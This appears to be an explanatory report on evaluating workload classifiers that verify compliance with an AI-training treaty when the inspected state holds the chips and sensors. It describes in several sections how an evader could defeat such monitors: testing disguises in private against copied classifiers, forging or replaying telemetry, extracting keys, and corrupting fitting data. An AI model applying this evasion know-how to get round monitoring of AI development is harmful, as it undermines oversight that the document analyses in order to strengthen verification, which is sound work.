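# Evaluating AI workload classifiers when the inspected state holds the equipment

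## Workload classifiers, the host state and three levels of attacker access

A workload classifier is a program that uses measured signals, such as power draw or temperature, to determine whether computer chips are training an artificial intelligence (AI) model, running an existing one, or doing other work. Researchers have proposed using these programs, also called detectors, to check compliance with an international agreement that limits AI training. The verifier, which may be another state, an inspectorate or a joint body, wants to know whether a declared data centre stays within the limit. The host state has the data centre on its territory and holds the chips.

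The classifier is hard to evaluate because the host state holds the equipment. A host state that means to cheat, or an operator acting for it, is an evader that tries to pass off prohibited training as permitted work. It can study the chips, and often the sensors and the classifier too, for as long as it likes before it risks anything. An evaluator can therefore learn little from accuracy on honest workloads without also stating what the evader knows, what it can try in private and what it can physically alter.

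### Why an agreement might cap training and allow inference

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is using the finished model to answer questions, write code or do other work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that treats the two differently. The treaty prohibits new training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and does not restrict smaller runs. Models that predate the agreement stay in use, but a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to their further training.

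Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so Scher and colleagues use the amount of training computation as a proxy for danger. Capping it holds back more capable models while preserving the benefits of current ones. They say controls on inference would have to be more invasive. Governments would need those controls as well if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or one that could automate much of AI development.

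People also disagree about what to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that some would measure only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, while others would include later training and even inference. If later training counts, the classifier has to detect brief adjustments to an existing model, some of which change only a small fraction of the weights and leave a fainter trace.

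Classifiers are one of several verification tools. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) named two violations that a verifier must be able to detect: unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. A classifier addresses only the training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and four include measuring devices inside or outside the chips. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, though, chip monitoring begins with telling inference from training. In the earlier *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that doing this from readings such as power consumption was "likely difficult" against well-resourced states, though perhaps feasible if the verifier had temporary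 access to the code and could therefore collect correctly labelled examples.

### How training and inference differ physically

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. In a forward pass, the chip runs tokens through the model's weights to produce a prediction. Inference consists only of forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the prediction's error, and a weight update (or optimizer update), which uses that result to change the weights.

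The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) conclude in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training, which needs both passes, uses about three times the energy of running the model on the same number of tokens. An evader can spread that energy use over time or train less, but cannot train the model without the backward pass and the weight update.

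The factor of three is not enough on its own to distinguish training from inference. A verifier who sees only power does not know how many tokens the chip processed, and a busy inference service can use as much energy as a modest training run. Rahman and Tajdari tested a related shortcut, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. Of the 286 non-training configurations they ran on one chip type, 101 fell inside the range typical of training. Their classifier therefore relies on how the signals change over time.

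Training produces recognisable patterns in power use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update makes training stand out most, because the chip's power drops briefly while it moves data to and from memory. When many chips train one model together, they also compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this cycle. In their model, an inference service has no steady cycle because it adds and drops users' requests at every step. However, the detector responds to any regular cycle in the right range, so other machinery can set it off.

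### From a sensor reading to a verdict

The sensor for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is a set of counters in the graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work. Once a second, the counters give nine readings, including power, temperature, memory in use, clock speeds and data traffic. Over a time window of, say, 30 seconds, the classifier collects 270 numbers.

It then reduces the window to 166 summary numbers, called features, such as the average and spread of each signal, how closely power now resembles power a few seconds ago, and how fast memory fills. A random forest turns the features into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the chip is training. The forest combines the answers of 400 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, fitted to labelled examples of training and other work. If the score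 exceeds a threshold, the classifier flags the window as training.

The verifier can move the threshold without refitting the classifier. One common method sets the threshold by the false alarm rate the verifier will tolerate. Kimpson and colleagues ran their detector on simulated permitted work and set the threshold at about 0.91, the score that only 1% of the traces exceeded. An example inference trace scored 0.73 and passed.

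Other designs instead test whether the work differs from what the operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a detector only to recordings of the declared work, so a high score means "unlike the declaration". This needs no examples of training or of disguises. The chain is otherwise the same: a current probe, five-second windows, 25 features, a score, and a threshold set so that 5% of windows in a separate recording of declared work exceed it. Kimpson also added a rule that the alarm starts only when the detector has flagged three of five consecutive windows.

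### Three places for the sensor

Telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, covers many signals and costs nothing to collect. Rahman and Tajdari used counters that Nvidia already builds into its GPUs. The weakness is that the operator's own software normally reads these counters.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured current at the board's power supply. They clamped a probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. This gives one signal instead of nine, but in far finer detail. The verifier owns the probe, but has to get it onto the hardware and probably has to keep watch on site.

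A single meter at the facility's power input covers the whole building and is the easiest to retrofit. It takes perhaps ten readings a second, a million times fewer than the board probe, and each reading combines the power draw of every job in the building after the power equipment has smoothed the signal. Kimpson and colleagues studied this case using simulated power data and found that their detector needs at least two readings a second. More detailed questions require a better meter, and Wasil and colleagues had earlier warned that coarse energy measurements might reveal only large violations.

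In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) weigh the same choice more broadly. Features built into chips would give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but they pose severe security problems, including suppliers the verifier cannot trust. Separate devices, such as power meters and network taps that record the data exchanged between chips, can be added to existing hardware. No position is best in every respect, and the choice also determines how much of the equipment the host state holds.

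### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of prohibited training that the classifier flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work that it flags. Suppose a verifier examines 1,000 windows, of which 100 contain prohibited training and 900 contain permitted work. If the classifier flags 90 of the 100 and 27 of the 900, its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 3%.

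The chance that an alarm is genuine depends on how common training is, as well as on the two rates. In the example, 90 of 117 alarms are genuine. If only 10 of the 1,000 windows held training, the same classifier would flag 9 of them and about 30 windows of permitted work, so about three in four alarms would be false. This second case applies to an inspectorate that expects most states to comply most of the time.

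Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so the first can't be interpreted without the second. The unit of counting matters just as much. On undisguised work, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, counted by window. At one verdict every 30 seconds, a chip running permitted work all day would be falsely flagged about 88 times. A verifier would have to combine windows before acting, as Kimpson's alarm rule does, and an evaluator should ask for both rates before and after combining.

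### What hosting gives the state

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets large data centres stay where they are, under private ownership, with monitoring added. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, but the operator would still run the machines. The host state would also have free access to the building before the inspectors arrive, and to any chips it keeps elsewhere. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. A cluster of that size is too small for a large training run, since one at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would take about two years, but the host state could use it to practise disguising workloads on chips identical to the monitored ones.

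The host state also has the advantage of time, because an agreement of this kind might last for decades and an evader can wait until its preparations are complete. It can also assign the work to people who build and run training systems professionally. Scher and Thiergart, as well as Baker and colleagues, start from these assumptions and ask what would work against a state determined to conceal a violation.

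The largest advantage is private testing, in which the evader tries disguises on the classifier, or on a copy of it, out of the verifier's sight. A cloud customer, who rents computing time from a provider, cannot do this. In Rahman and Tajdari's account, the customer controls only the software it runs, while the provider controls the operating system and the hardware. The provider monitors each attempt, and a failed one can leave a flag on the record. A hardware operator controls all of the software and owns or runs the machines.

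Suppose an evader has thought of twenty disguises, each with an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier. A cloud customer who tries one has a 95% chance of being flagged at the first attempt. A host state with a copy of the classifier can test all twenty in private and use only one that works. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An average detection rate of 95% across disguises is therefore a good estimate of the chance of catching the customer, but it greatly overstates the chance of catching the host state.

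Rahman and Tajdari expect disguises made for one kind of evader to work reasonably well for the other, because the backward pass uses the same energy for both. This is plausible once a disguise has been found, but the customer lacks the host state's freedom to search for one.

### White-box, gray-box and query access

An evader's private tests are only as good as the stand-in classifier it tests against, which depends on what the evader knows. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017; first published in a journal in 2014) proposed describing an attacker's knowledge in five parts: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and kind of decision rule, the fitted rule with its parameters, and any feedback the classifier gives. They were writing about spam filters, fingerprint readers and network security, but the list applies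 to workload classifiers with little change.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) names common levels of attacker access. With white-box access, the evader knows everything about the classifier, including its signals, features, parameters and threshold. With gray-box access, the evader knows part of the classifier, typically the method and the features but not the fitted parameters. With query access, often called black-box access in the literature, the evader can submit workloads and see the verdict or score, but not the classifier's internals.

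The table fills in each entry for an invented classifier that reads the supply current of one board.

| Item | The invented classifier | White-box access | Gray-box access | Query access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Supply current, 200,000 readings a second, 10-second windows | Known | Known | General kind guessed from the visible probe |
| Features | 20 summary numbers per window | Known | Known | Unknown |
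| Algorithm | Random forest of 300 trees | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Parameters | The questions and branch values in the fitted trees | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Threshold | Flag if the score exceeds 0.60 | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fitting data | 4,000 labelled recordings | Known | Unknown; the evader records its own | Unknown; the evader records its own |
| Form of output | A score from 0 to 1, then "flag" or "no flag" | Score and verdict, from an exact copy | None from the real classifier | "Flag" or "no flag" only |
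| Number of queries | Set by the verifier | Unlimited, on the copy | None on the real classifier; unlimited on a substitute | 500 |

The columns are examples, and the boundaries between them are loose. A gray-box evader might also have 500 queries, and a query-access evader might see the score as well as the verdict. Seeing the score helps the evader a lot, because it shows whether the last change brought the workload closer to the threshold and not just which side it fell on. A claim of "gray-box" robustness is hard to interpret unless the test report fills in every row.

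The cells marked "unknown" also offer less protection than they appear to. A gray-box evader can collect its own recordings, train a substitute classifier on them, and practice on it without limit. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker starts with zero knowledge, because it knows what task the classifier performs and must have some idea of which changes would affect the result. Here the treaty would state the task, and a clamp around a power cable reveals which signal is being measured.

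Published experiments have given evaders quite different levels of access, so their detection rates cannot be compared directly. Kimpson and colleagues assume an operator who knows everything except the random noise in each reading, including the detector, its parameters, its threshold and the meter's specification. They did not test an adaptive evader, who designs the disguise against the particular classifier in use. Rahman and Tajdari gave their evader the classifier's internals in the last of five rounds. White-box testing covers the worst case for attacker knowledge, but whether evaluators should assume it by default is disputed.

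### Knowing the detector and tampering with it

All three levels describe what the attacker knows. Biggio and colleagues define an attacker's capability separately, as its control over the data used to train the classifier and the data it classifies. An evader with white-box access may still have to run a real workload in front of a sensor that reports accurately, while one that doesn't know how the classifier works may be able to feed it false readings.

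False readings defeat any classifier, however good it is. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software under the operator's control could report fabricated telemetry, or replay a recording of permitted work while training goes on. The classifier would then judge the false record correctly but be wrong about what the chip was doing. Hardening a classifier, which means refitting it on examples of known disguises, does not prevent this.

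Rahman and Tajdari make their results conditional on three protections they did not build. The monitor must read the counters by a path the operator cannot alter. The chip must sign its readings, with a safeguard against replay. There must also be proof that the monitoring program has not been replaced, for instance with a version that labels everything as inference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists resistance to physical attack by well-resourced actors, potentially including states, among the open problems for such hardware.

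An external sensor addresses only some of these concerns. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator cannot tamper with the meter but can change the power equipment between the chips and the meter. They test partial smoothing of the signal, but not energy storage large enough to flatten it entirely. Kimpson assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe, but considers one who corrupts the reference recordings through the workloads it runs while the verifier makes them. The detector is then trained on misleading data even though the probe's measurements are accurate.

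An evader who opens a sealed device can copy its parameters or change what it reports. Copying the parameters gives the evader white-box access, but if the device is then closed again, every later reading may still be genuine. Changing what the device reports is tampering. A seal that reveals the opening helps against both, but the copied parameters remain useful to the evader even after the verifier replaces the device with an identical one, whereas the tampering does not.

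Evaluators therefore have to state which tampering each test of a classifier rules out, separately for the sensor, the link that carries its readings, the program and the fitting data. For the invented classifier, a complete statement might be that the evader has white-box access and cannot tamper with the probe, link or program, but that the reference recordings were made on the evader's own chips and could be corrupted. A detection rate measured with uncorrupted reference recordings would not apply to that case, even if the evader in the test knew every parameter.

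## Listing what the host state can learn from the equipment it holds

A result such as "90% detection against a gray-box evader" applies only if the host state lacks whatever the test withheld from the evader. An evaluator can check this with an inventory that has one row for each part of the measuring system. Each row records where the part is, how the host state could learn about it, and whether the verifier would notice if it did.

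### Eight parts and five routes

The inventory needs at least eight rows. Five are familiar: the sensor, the feature code, the fitted parameters, the threshold and the fitting data. The sixth is telemetry firmware, a low-level program in the chip or measuring device that turns the sensor's readings into numbers. The seventh is keys, the secret numbers a device uses to sign its readings or decrypt its own program. The eighth is the measurement schedule, which determines when the sensor records if it does not record continuously.

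The host state may learn much about the equipment through disclosure under the treaty, because it has good reason to ask what a device does before admitting it to a data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's architecture and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text. Baker and colleagues propose network taps that both sides have vetted, and they want the security features of future AI chips to be based on open-source designs. Such vetting gives the host state the circuit layout and program code, except for any parts the treaty exempts.

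The host state can also read published papers and datasets, or buy the same sensors and chips on the open market, and the verifier would not notice. Examining the hosted unit is riskier, because doing so may break a seal or leave the unit out of service when an inspector visits.

The host state can spy on the verifier or its suppliers to learn about parts that never enter its territory. Rahman and Tajdari had this kind of espionage in mind for their white-box round, which they call a "disaster scenario" equivalent to a developer infiltrating the governing agency and stealing the classifier. But if the classifier runs on equipment in the host state's own building, the host state may be able to obtain it without infiltrating anyone.

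How secret a part is depends on the easiest route by which the host state can learn about it. Strong encryption in the hosted unit does little to keep feature code secret if the verifier's own researchers have published it, so the evaluator has to fill in all five routes for every row.

### What open research has already disclosed

Much of what the host state could learn from the equipment is already in published research. Rahman and Tajdari published their signals, features and random-forest settings. They also released the classifier and the source code of every workload, including disguised training, and invited others to publish strategies that might defeat it. Anyone who deployed that classifier unchanged would face an evader with white-box access from the start.

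The host state could also reproduce the fitting data with little computing. Rahman and Tajdari's recordings took about 117 GPU-hours. A 16-chip cluster, which the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could supply that in less than eight hours. The host state's chips would not need to match the monitored ones exactly. Rahman and Tajdari fitted the classifier on eight of nine GPU models and tested it on the one left out, and it was right more than 99% of the time on undisguised work whichever model they left out. Classifiers fitted on recordings from a single consumer card did far worse, often scoring below 50% on datacentre chips.

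Gargiulo and Kulp disclosed as much about the off-chip probe. They defined all 30 features, published the thresholds of an extra rule for the hardest disguise, and released all 1,610 recordings, 680 of which show disguised training. Their probe, which measures electric current, can be bought off the shelf. One that took far fewer readings would work almost as well, since keeping only one reading in 256 lowered accuracy on undisguised work from 96.6% to 94.6%. A host state can therefore learn about the sensor, the features and the typical signals without touching any treaty equipment.

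Some of the relevant data come from research unrelated to verification. NLR's *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, from a US energy laboratory, contains labelled power recordings of training and inference, along with modelled profiles of whole facilities, for energy planning. *Characterization of high-resolution AI data center training workloads on single and multiple GPU nodes* adds recordings of 32 training sessions on eight-GPU machines and 40 on consumer hardware, made at sub-second resolution to study the effect on power grids. A verifier that kept its own classifier research secret would still have little control over what grid engineers publish.

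Even when a classifier's design is published, the verifier can refit it on private recordings, change some features and choose its own threshold. The evader then has gray-box access, because it knows the method and can make a fair guess at the features. Later tests must measure how closely a copy built by the evader matches the real classifier. In the inventory, the evaluator should mark such a part "approximately known" and give the publication date.

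### Three designs worked through

The table fills in the inventory for three designs. Each entry gives the part's location and the easiest routes to it. Espionage could reach every part, so the table lists it only where the host state has no easier route to the part itself.

| Part | Classifier in chip firmware | Sealed unit beside the rack | Off-chip probe, raw signal leaves the site |
|---|---|---|---|
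| Sensor | Every chip; buying or already owning one | The unit; disclosure or buying the same parts | The power cable; disclosure or buying the same probe |
| Telemetry firmware | Every chip; examination | The unit; disclosure or examination | The recorder on site; disclosure or buying the same recorder |
| Feature code | Every chip; publications or examination | The unit; disclosure, publications or examination | The verifier's offices; publications or espionage |
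| Fitted parameters | Every chip; examination | The unit; examination | The verifier's offices; espionage |
| Threshold | Every chip; examination | The unit; examination | The verifier's offices; espionage |
| Fitting data | The verifier's offices; espionage, or recording similar data | The verifier's offices; espionage, or recording similar data | The verifier's offices; espionage, or recording similar data |
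| Keys | Every chip; examination | The unit; examination | The recorder on site, for signing only; examination |
| Measurement schedule | Every chip, if fixed in advance; examination | The unit, if fixed in advance; examination | The verifier's offices, if fixed in advance; espionage |

**Chip firmware.** This design exposes the most, because every chip of the model carries the whole classifier, including chips that the host state keeps outside monitored facilities. Inspectors never see those chips, so sealing the monitored ones does not keep the classifier secret. The host state can also sacrifice some of them while trying to extract it. None of the three protections that Rahman and Tajdari require is meant to hide the classifier. Their secure boot would prove that nobody had replaced the parameters, but an evader could still have read them. If the secret were in the silicon, a leak would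 also be slow to repair, because hardware changes take a long time to reach commercial production, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

The verifier can number sealed units, count them and expect each one back, so any unit the host state examines is one the verifier will look for. It can also load different keys and parameters into each unit, so that opening one does not expose those in the rest. This protection depends on procedure as much as engineering. If inspectors come twice a year, the host state has months to examine a unit between visits, and if it may dispose of units that break down, it can report one broken and keep it. An evaluator should therefore record the longest interval between inspections and what happens to failed units.

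With an **off-chip probe**, the classifier's features, parameters and threshold never enter the host state's territory. The host state can clamp its own probe to the same cable and record the same signal, so it can learn exactly what the verifier receives, but not how the verifier analyses it. Extracting the recorder's signing key would reveal nothing about the classifier, but it would let the host state forge readings, so the evaluator also has to list key extraction under tampering.

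The third design requires more of the host state, which must let a detailed signal from its chips leave the country. At ten million two-byte readings a second, one board produces 20 megabytes a second, and 10,000 boards produce 200 gigabytes a second. Keeping one reading in 256 would bring the total below 1 gigabyte a second, with the small loss of accuracy that Gargiulo and Kulp measured. That reduction might not reassure a state that worries about revealing its models' secrets. Moving the feature code back on site as a compromise would also move its row of the inventory into the second column.

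### What chip makers promise, and what they exclude

Many entries in the first two columns depend on how well hardware can hide data from the people who hold it. The closest commercial product is confidential computing, which chip makers sell to customers who rent machines in other people's data centres. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that the operator's software cannot read. The processor also provides attestation, a signed statement of what hardware and programs are running, which the customer can check remotely. A hosted classifier would need the trusted execution environment to hide its parameters and attestation to show the verifier that they have not changed.

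*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software attacks, replayed data and "basic physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's confidential mode addresses, but places "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. In full confidential mode, the GPU switches off its performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. This mode is supposed to hide the classifier, but a classifier that relied on those counters would need an exception to that protection.

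One of Nvidia's stated goals is to prevent a device inserted on a memory or data connection from reading code or data. But the confidential mode also depends on a main processor from Intel or AMD, and both companies exclude this kind of attack on their own memory from the threats they defend against. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) took the same position on the DDR5 attack and on two earlier ones, Wiretap and Battering RAM, which affected an older generation of its processors.

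AMD and Intel were responding to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors that Intel's own checks rated fully trusted and up to date. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, and much of it was available second-hand. With an extracted key, they could sign false statements about any machine. They also used an attestation from a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work with no protection. They attacked AMD's newest server processors too, and extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

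Previous work had estimated the cost of such a setup at roughly $170,000, which a state could easily afford. The actual cost was at least 170 times lower. The size of that error matters more than the cost itself, because it should make an evaluator wary of any entry marked "too expensive to extract" when nobody has tried to do it cheaply.

Two of their demonstrations are closely relevant to a hosted classifier. In one commercial network, an operator could extract configuration secrets without detection, and a classifier's threshold is a similar kind of secret. In another, every participating machine held the same master key, so extracting it from one machine exposed the entire network. A verifier that loads identical parameters into every sealed unit would create the same weakness.

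Customers have responded by checking that a processor is in a trusted data centre, or by accepting only listed processors known to be in secure places. Neither remedy works under a treaty, because the host state runs the site. A processor could be genuine, listed and in the right place, and still be controlled by the party under inspection. The makers also cannot repair the processors already installed. Intel has indicated that it cannot change their memory encryption with an update, and Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain usable for the foreseeable future.

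But they did not extract anything from the GPU, so the result applies most directly to a classifier on the server's main processor. Evidence on GPU firmware is thinner. Nvidia's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023) explains that the company began encrypting firmware with its T4 chip so that attackers could not easily search it for weaknesses. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) still reconstructs much of the confidential mode from scattered documents, experiments and the one open-source component. Gu and colleagues had to make informed guesses about some parts that their experiments could not reach. Encryption therefore kept some details from a capable research group, but this does not show that it would keep them from a state that owns thousands of the chips.

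### What a tamper-response standard requires

Governments certify equipment designed to resist tampering by whoever holds it. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for devices and programs that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection beyond production-grade components. A Level 2 device must show evidence of tampering, for example through a seal or coating. Level 3 adds circuitry that erases the secrets when someone opens a cover or door. A Level 4 device must detect penetration of its enclosure from any direction and immediately erase its secrets. It must also respond when voltage or temperature leaves the normal range.

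A FIPS 140-3 Level 2 seal shows the verifier that someone has opened the unit, but the host state already has the classifier's parameters by then. Level 3 erasure can keep the host state from obtaining them, provided that the designers include the parameters and threshold among the secrets to erase, or encrypt them under a key that the device erases. An evaluator who finds "FIPS 140-3 Level 3" in a specification should ask which items the erasure covers.

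Certification to a given level shows that a laboratory found the required protections in place, but not how many years or how much money it would take to defeat the device. The standard also suits a compact module better than a rack of servers, whose enclosure has to let in large amounts of power and cooling. Baker and colleagues list suitable tamper-proof server enclosures among the things someone still has to design and manufacture. Erasure also creates a diplomatic problem, because a power fault or a rough delivery might trigger it, leaving the verifier with an empty device and no proof of who was at fault.

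### A console that resisted its owners for twelve years

The Xbox One, a games console that Microsoft began selling in 2013, is probably the best counterexample to quick extraction. Its owners had a strong incentive to break its security, which could let them run unauthorised software, and they could buy as many consoles as they liked and work on them undisturbed. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that it went largely unbroken for more than a decade, while other consoles of its era were broken. In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a physical attack on its boot ROM, the permanently stored code that the chip runs first.

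Semiconductor Engineering credits layered defences, a hardened boot process and strong cryptography, all of which treaty equipment could use. From its first instruction, a sealed unit could run only programs with a valid signature, and it could keep its secrets behind several barriers so that one failure would not expose them.

Secrecy about the design seems to have mattered less. According to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026), the engineer Tony Chen publicly explained in 2019 how his team had secured the Xbox One, and the console then went about seven more years without a major hack. This is encouraging for a treaty under which both sides vet the equipment, since disclosing the design need not expose the keys.

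Treaty equipment would also have an advantage over the console, because a verifier can hand out a few thousand sealed units and demand every one back. A host state would have to explain each missing unit, whereas anyone could buy Microsoft's console, so hobbyists could ruin one after another while they learned. A classifier in the firmware of commercial chips lacks this advantage.

Planning for twelve years of secrecy would still be optimistic. TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit cracks unbreakable Xbox One silicon* calls the Xbox One hack the first "public, reproducible" breach of the console's hardware defences. But a state that extracted a classifier would keep quiet about it, so the verifier might never learn when the secrecy ended. The console's attackers were hobbyists and independent researchers, without a state's laboratories. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally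 been hacked* reports that the attack works only on the original version of the console but that Microsoft cannot patch it.

An evaluator should record an estimated lifetime for each secret in a hosted unit, along with the evidence for that estimate. Public examples range from attacks that cost less than $1,000 to a consumer device that resisted attack for about twelve years. An agreement meant to last for decades would outlast even that device's protection, so the inventory also needs a date by which the verifier will replace each secret or start treating it as known.

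### Starting from equipment that nobody trusts

Another approach is to look for measurements that remain useful when the verifier trusts none of the computing equipment. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, distinguish four cases by which parts the verifier can trust. They call the computer that contains the GPU the "host", but it appears as "server" in the table to avoid confusion with the host state.

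| Case | Server | GPU | What the verifier still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untrusted | Untrusted | Any report it can take at face value |
| 2 | Trusted only inside a protected area of its processor | Untrusted | Assurance that the GPU behaves correctly |
| 3 | Protected by the makers' confidential mode | Protected by the same mode | Guaranteed control of the firmware and a full account of use |
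| 4 | Trusted | Untrusted | More than coarse readings of the GPU's activity |

Monfared and colleagues concentrate on the first case because it is the most general and the most adversarial. Even in the other three cases, where part of the system is trusted, the verifier often lacks a detailed view of how the GPU is being used. They also doubt the trusted parts now available, because counters could be forged, the H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments. A classifier in chip firmware belongs to the third case if the confidential mode holds and to the first if it fails, so an evaluator should test it under both.

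Their probes ask the GPU to do something and time the answer. The verifier sends a puzzle containing new random numbers, the GPU solves it, and the verifier checks both the solution and the delay. A GPU that is busy with other work answers more slowly. Three kinds of puzzle load different parts of the chip:

- The first requires a search through many candidate inputs for one whose hash, a scrambled digest of the input, falls below a target. It measures parallel computing and, in the version they built, memory use.
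- The second is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the last. It measures how fast the chip can work through a sequence, and its timing is much steadier.
- The third multiplies large matrices, which occupies the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.

The verifier averages the delay over many rounds and checks that it does not exceed 1/λ seconds, where λ is the minimum number of puzzles the GPU must solve per second. For the search puzzle, a single delay is weak evidence because solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. If an idle GPU takes 2 seconds on average, about one answer in seven will take more than 4 seconds by chance. The average of 100 answers has a standard error of only 0.2 seconds, so hidden work that raised the average solving time by 30%, to 2.6 seconds, would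 put it three standard errors above the idle average. This test requires 100 rounds of puzzles and the power to run them.

The memory probe has a lower overhead. The verifier first fills much of the GPU's memory with a block of random data, 60 gigabytes in the tests on an H100. Then, at a random moment in each two-minute period, it sends new random numbers, which the GPU must combine with data read from the block in an unpredictable order. If the operator has moved the block to the server's main memory to free up space, the data must travel over a slower link. In the tests this added more than 350 milliseconds, which made it easy to tell that the block had been moved. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same chip, part of the block no longer fitted in the GPU's memory, and the delay revealed this.

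The probes measure how busy a chip is and whether its memory is occupied. Monfared and colleagues tested them alongside language models doing inference. A verifier could use them to check that a chip declared idle is idle, or to keep so much of its memory full that a large model would not fit. None of the probes is a workload classifier, and telling training from inference would need further evidence.

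Monfared and colleagues "make no claim of full adversarial resistance" and describe the measurements as heuristic indicators of use. They set no formal thresholds and did not measure false alarms or missed detections, so an evaluator cannot yet give a detection rate for any of the probes. They also accept that a different GPU of the same model could answer in place of the one being tested. That may be tolerable in other settings, but a host state is likely to own identical chips elsewhere, so the evaluator would have to rule this out another way, for instance by controlling the connections out of the building.

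The probes are an example of an inventory row in which the host state gains nothing by examining the equipment. Even if it knows the puzzles, the program and the size of the memory block in full, it cannot learn the random numbers or the time of the next challenge by studying the hardware, because they do not exist until the verifier draws them. This assumes that the verifier draws them on equipment the host state has never held.

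## Checking past cases in which the watched party held the detector

An inventory of what a host state could learn from its equipment does not show whether the state would make the effort or how much it would gain. No host state has yet held a workload classifier under a treaty, so an evaluator has to look at other fields where the watched party held the detector, or a copy of it, and could use it in private. The closest parallel is drug testing in sport. East Germany, and later Russia, used officially accredited laboratories to test their own athletes before anyone else could.

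### East Germany's departure controls

In the mid-1970s, international competitions began testing athletes' urine for anabolic steroids, which build muscle. The East German government was organising its athletes' use of these drugs and feared that a successful athlete would test positive abroad. In October 1974, a commission of the ruling party approved a secret plan for the programme, which included research on avoiding detection. Franke and Berendonk reconstructed the programme from secret reports, doctoral theses and police files in *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes*, and found that it treated more than 2,000 athletes a year.

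The detector was a laboratory at Kreischa that the International Olympic Committee (IOC) had accredited to test for drugs. According to Franke and Berendonk, its main use was to keep other laboratories from catching East German athletes. After the shot-putter Ilona Slupianek tested positive in 1977, every athlete had to give a urine sample a few days before leaving for a competition with drug tests. The laboratory sent the results to sports officials in code, first by telephone and then in writing, and anyone who tested positive stayed at home. The procedure was commonly called *Ausreisekontrolle*, or "departure control".

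This worked because the benefits of steroids outlast their traces. Athletes took the drugs during training and stopped before competing, so the main uncertainty was whether they had stopped early enough. Testing at Kreischa could settle that for each athlete. The *Bericht der Unabhängigen Dopingkommission* (1991), the report of an independent German commission, later concluded that departure controls had left athletes and coaches with almost no risk. It also found that research on concealing drug use had been part of the state's central research plan.

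Nobody has quantified how much the controls helped. Franke and Berendonk call them "apparently effective" and point to several last-minute exclusions, some of prominent athletes. The exclusions show that Kreischa found drugs in athletes who were about to travel, but not how many of those athletes a foreign laboratory would have caught.

The programme also exploited a gap in the tests. The body makes testosterone naturally, and early tests could not tell whether an athlete had taken more. Athletes in several countries therefore switched to it in the last weeks before a competition. When a West German laboratory in Cologne reanalysed leftover urine from the 1980 Moscow Olympics, 7.1% of the women's samples showed signs of added testosterone. That figure covers athletes from every country, so it shows how much the tests missed overall but not East Germany's share. Such findings became rare after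 sports authorities introduced a testosterone test in 1982, yet East German athletes kept using the hormone until the late 1980s. Some users had probably learned to stay under the new threshold.

East Germany tested its athletes privately in its own laboratory, and a security plan from January 1979 also provided for spying on foreign sports and research institutions, especially on improvements in drug detection. Officials learned from the private tests how an athlete would fare against the current tests, and spying could give them early notice of new ones.

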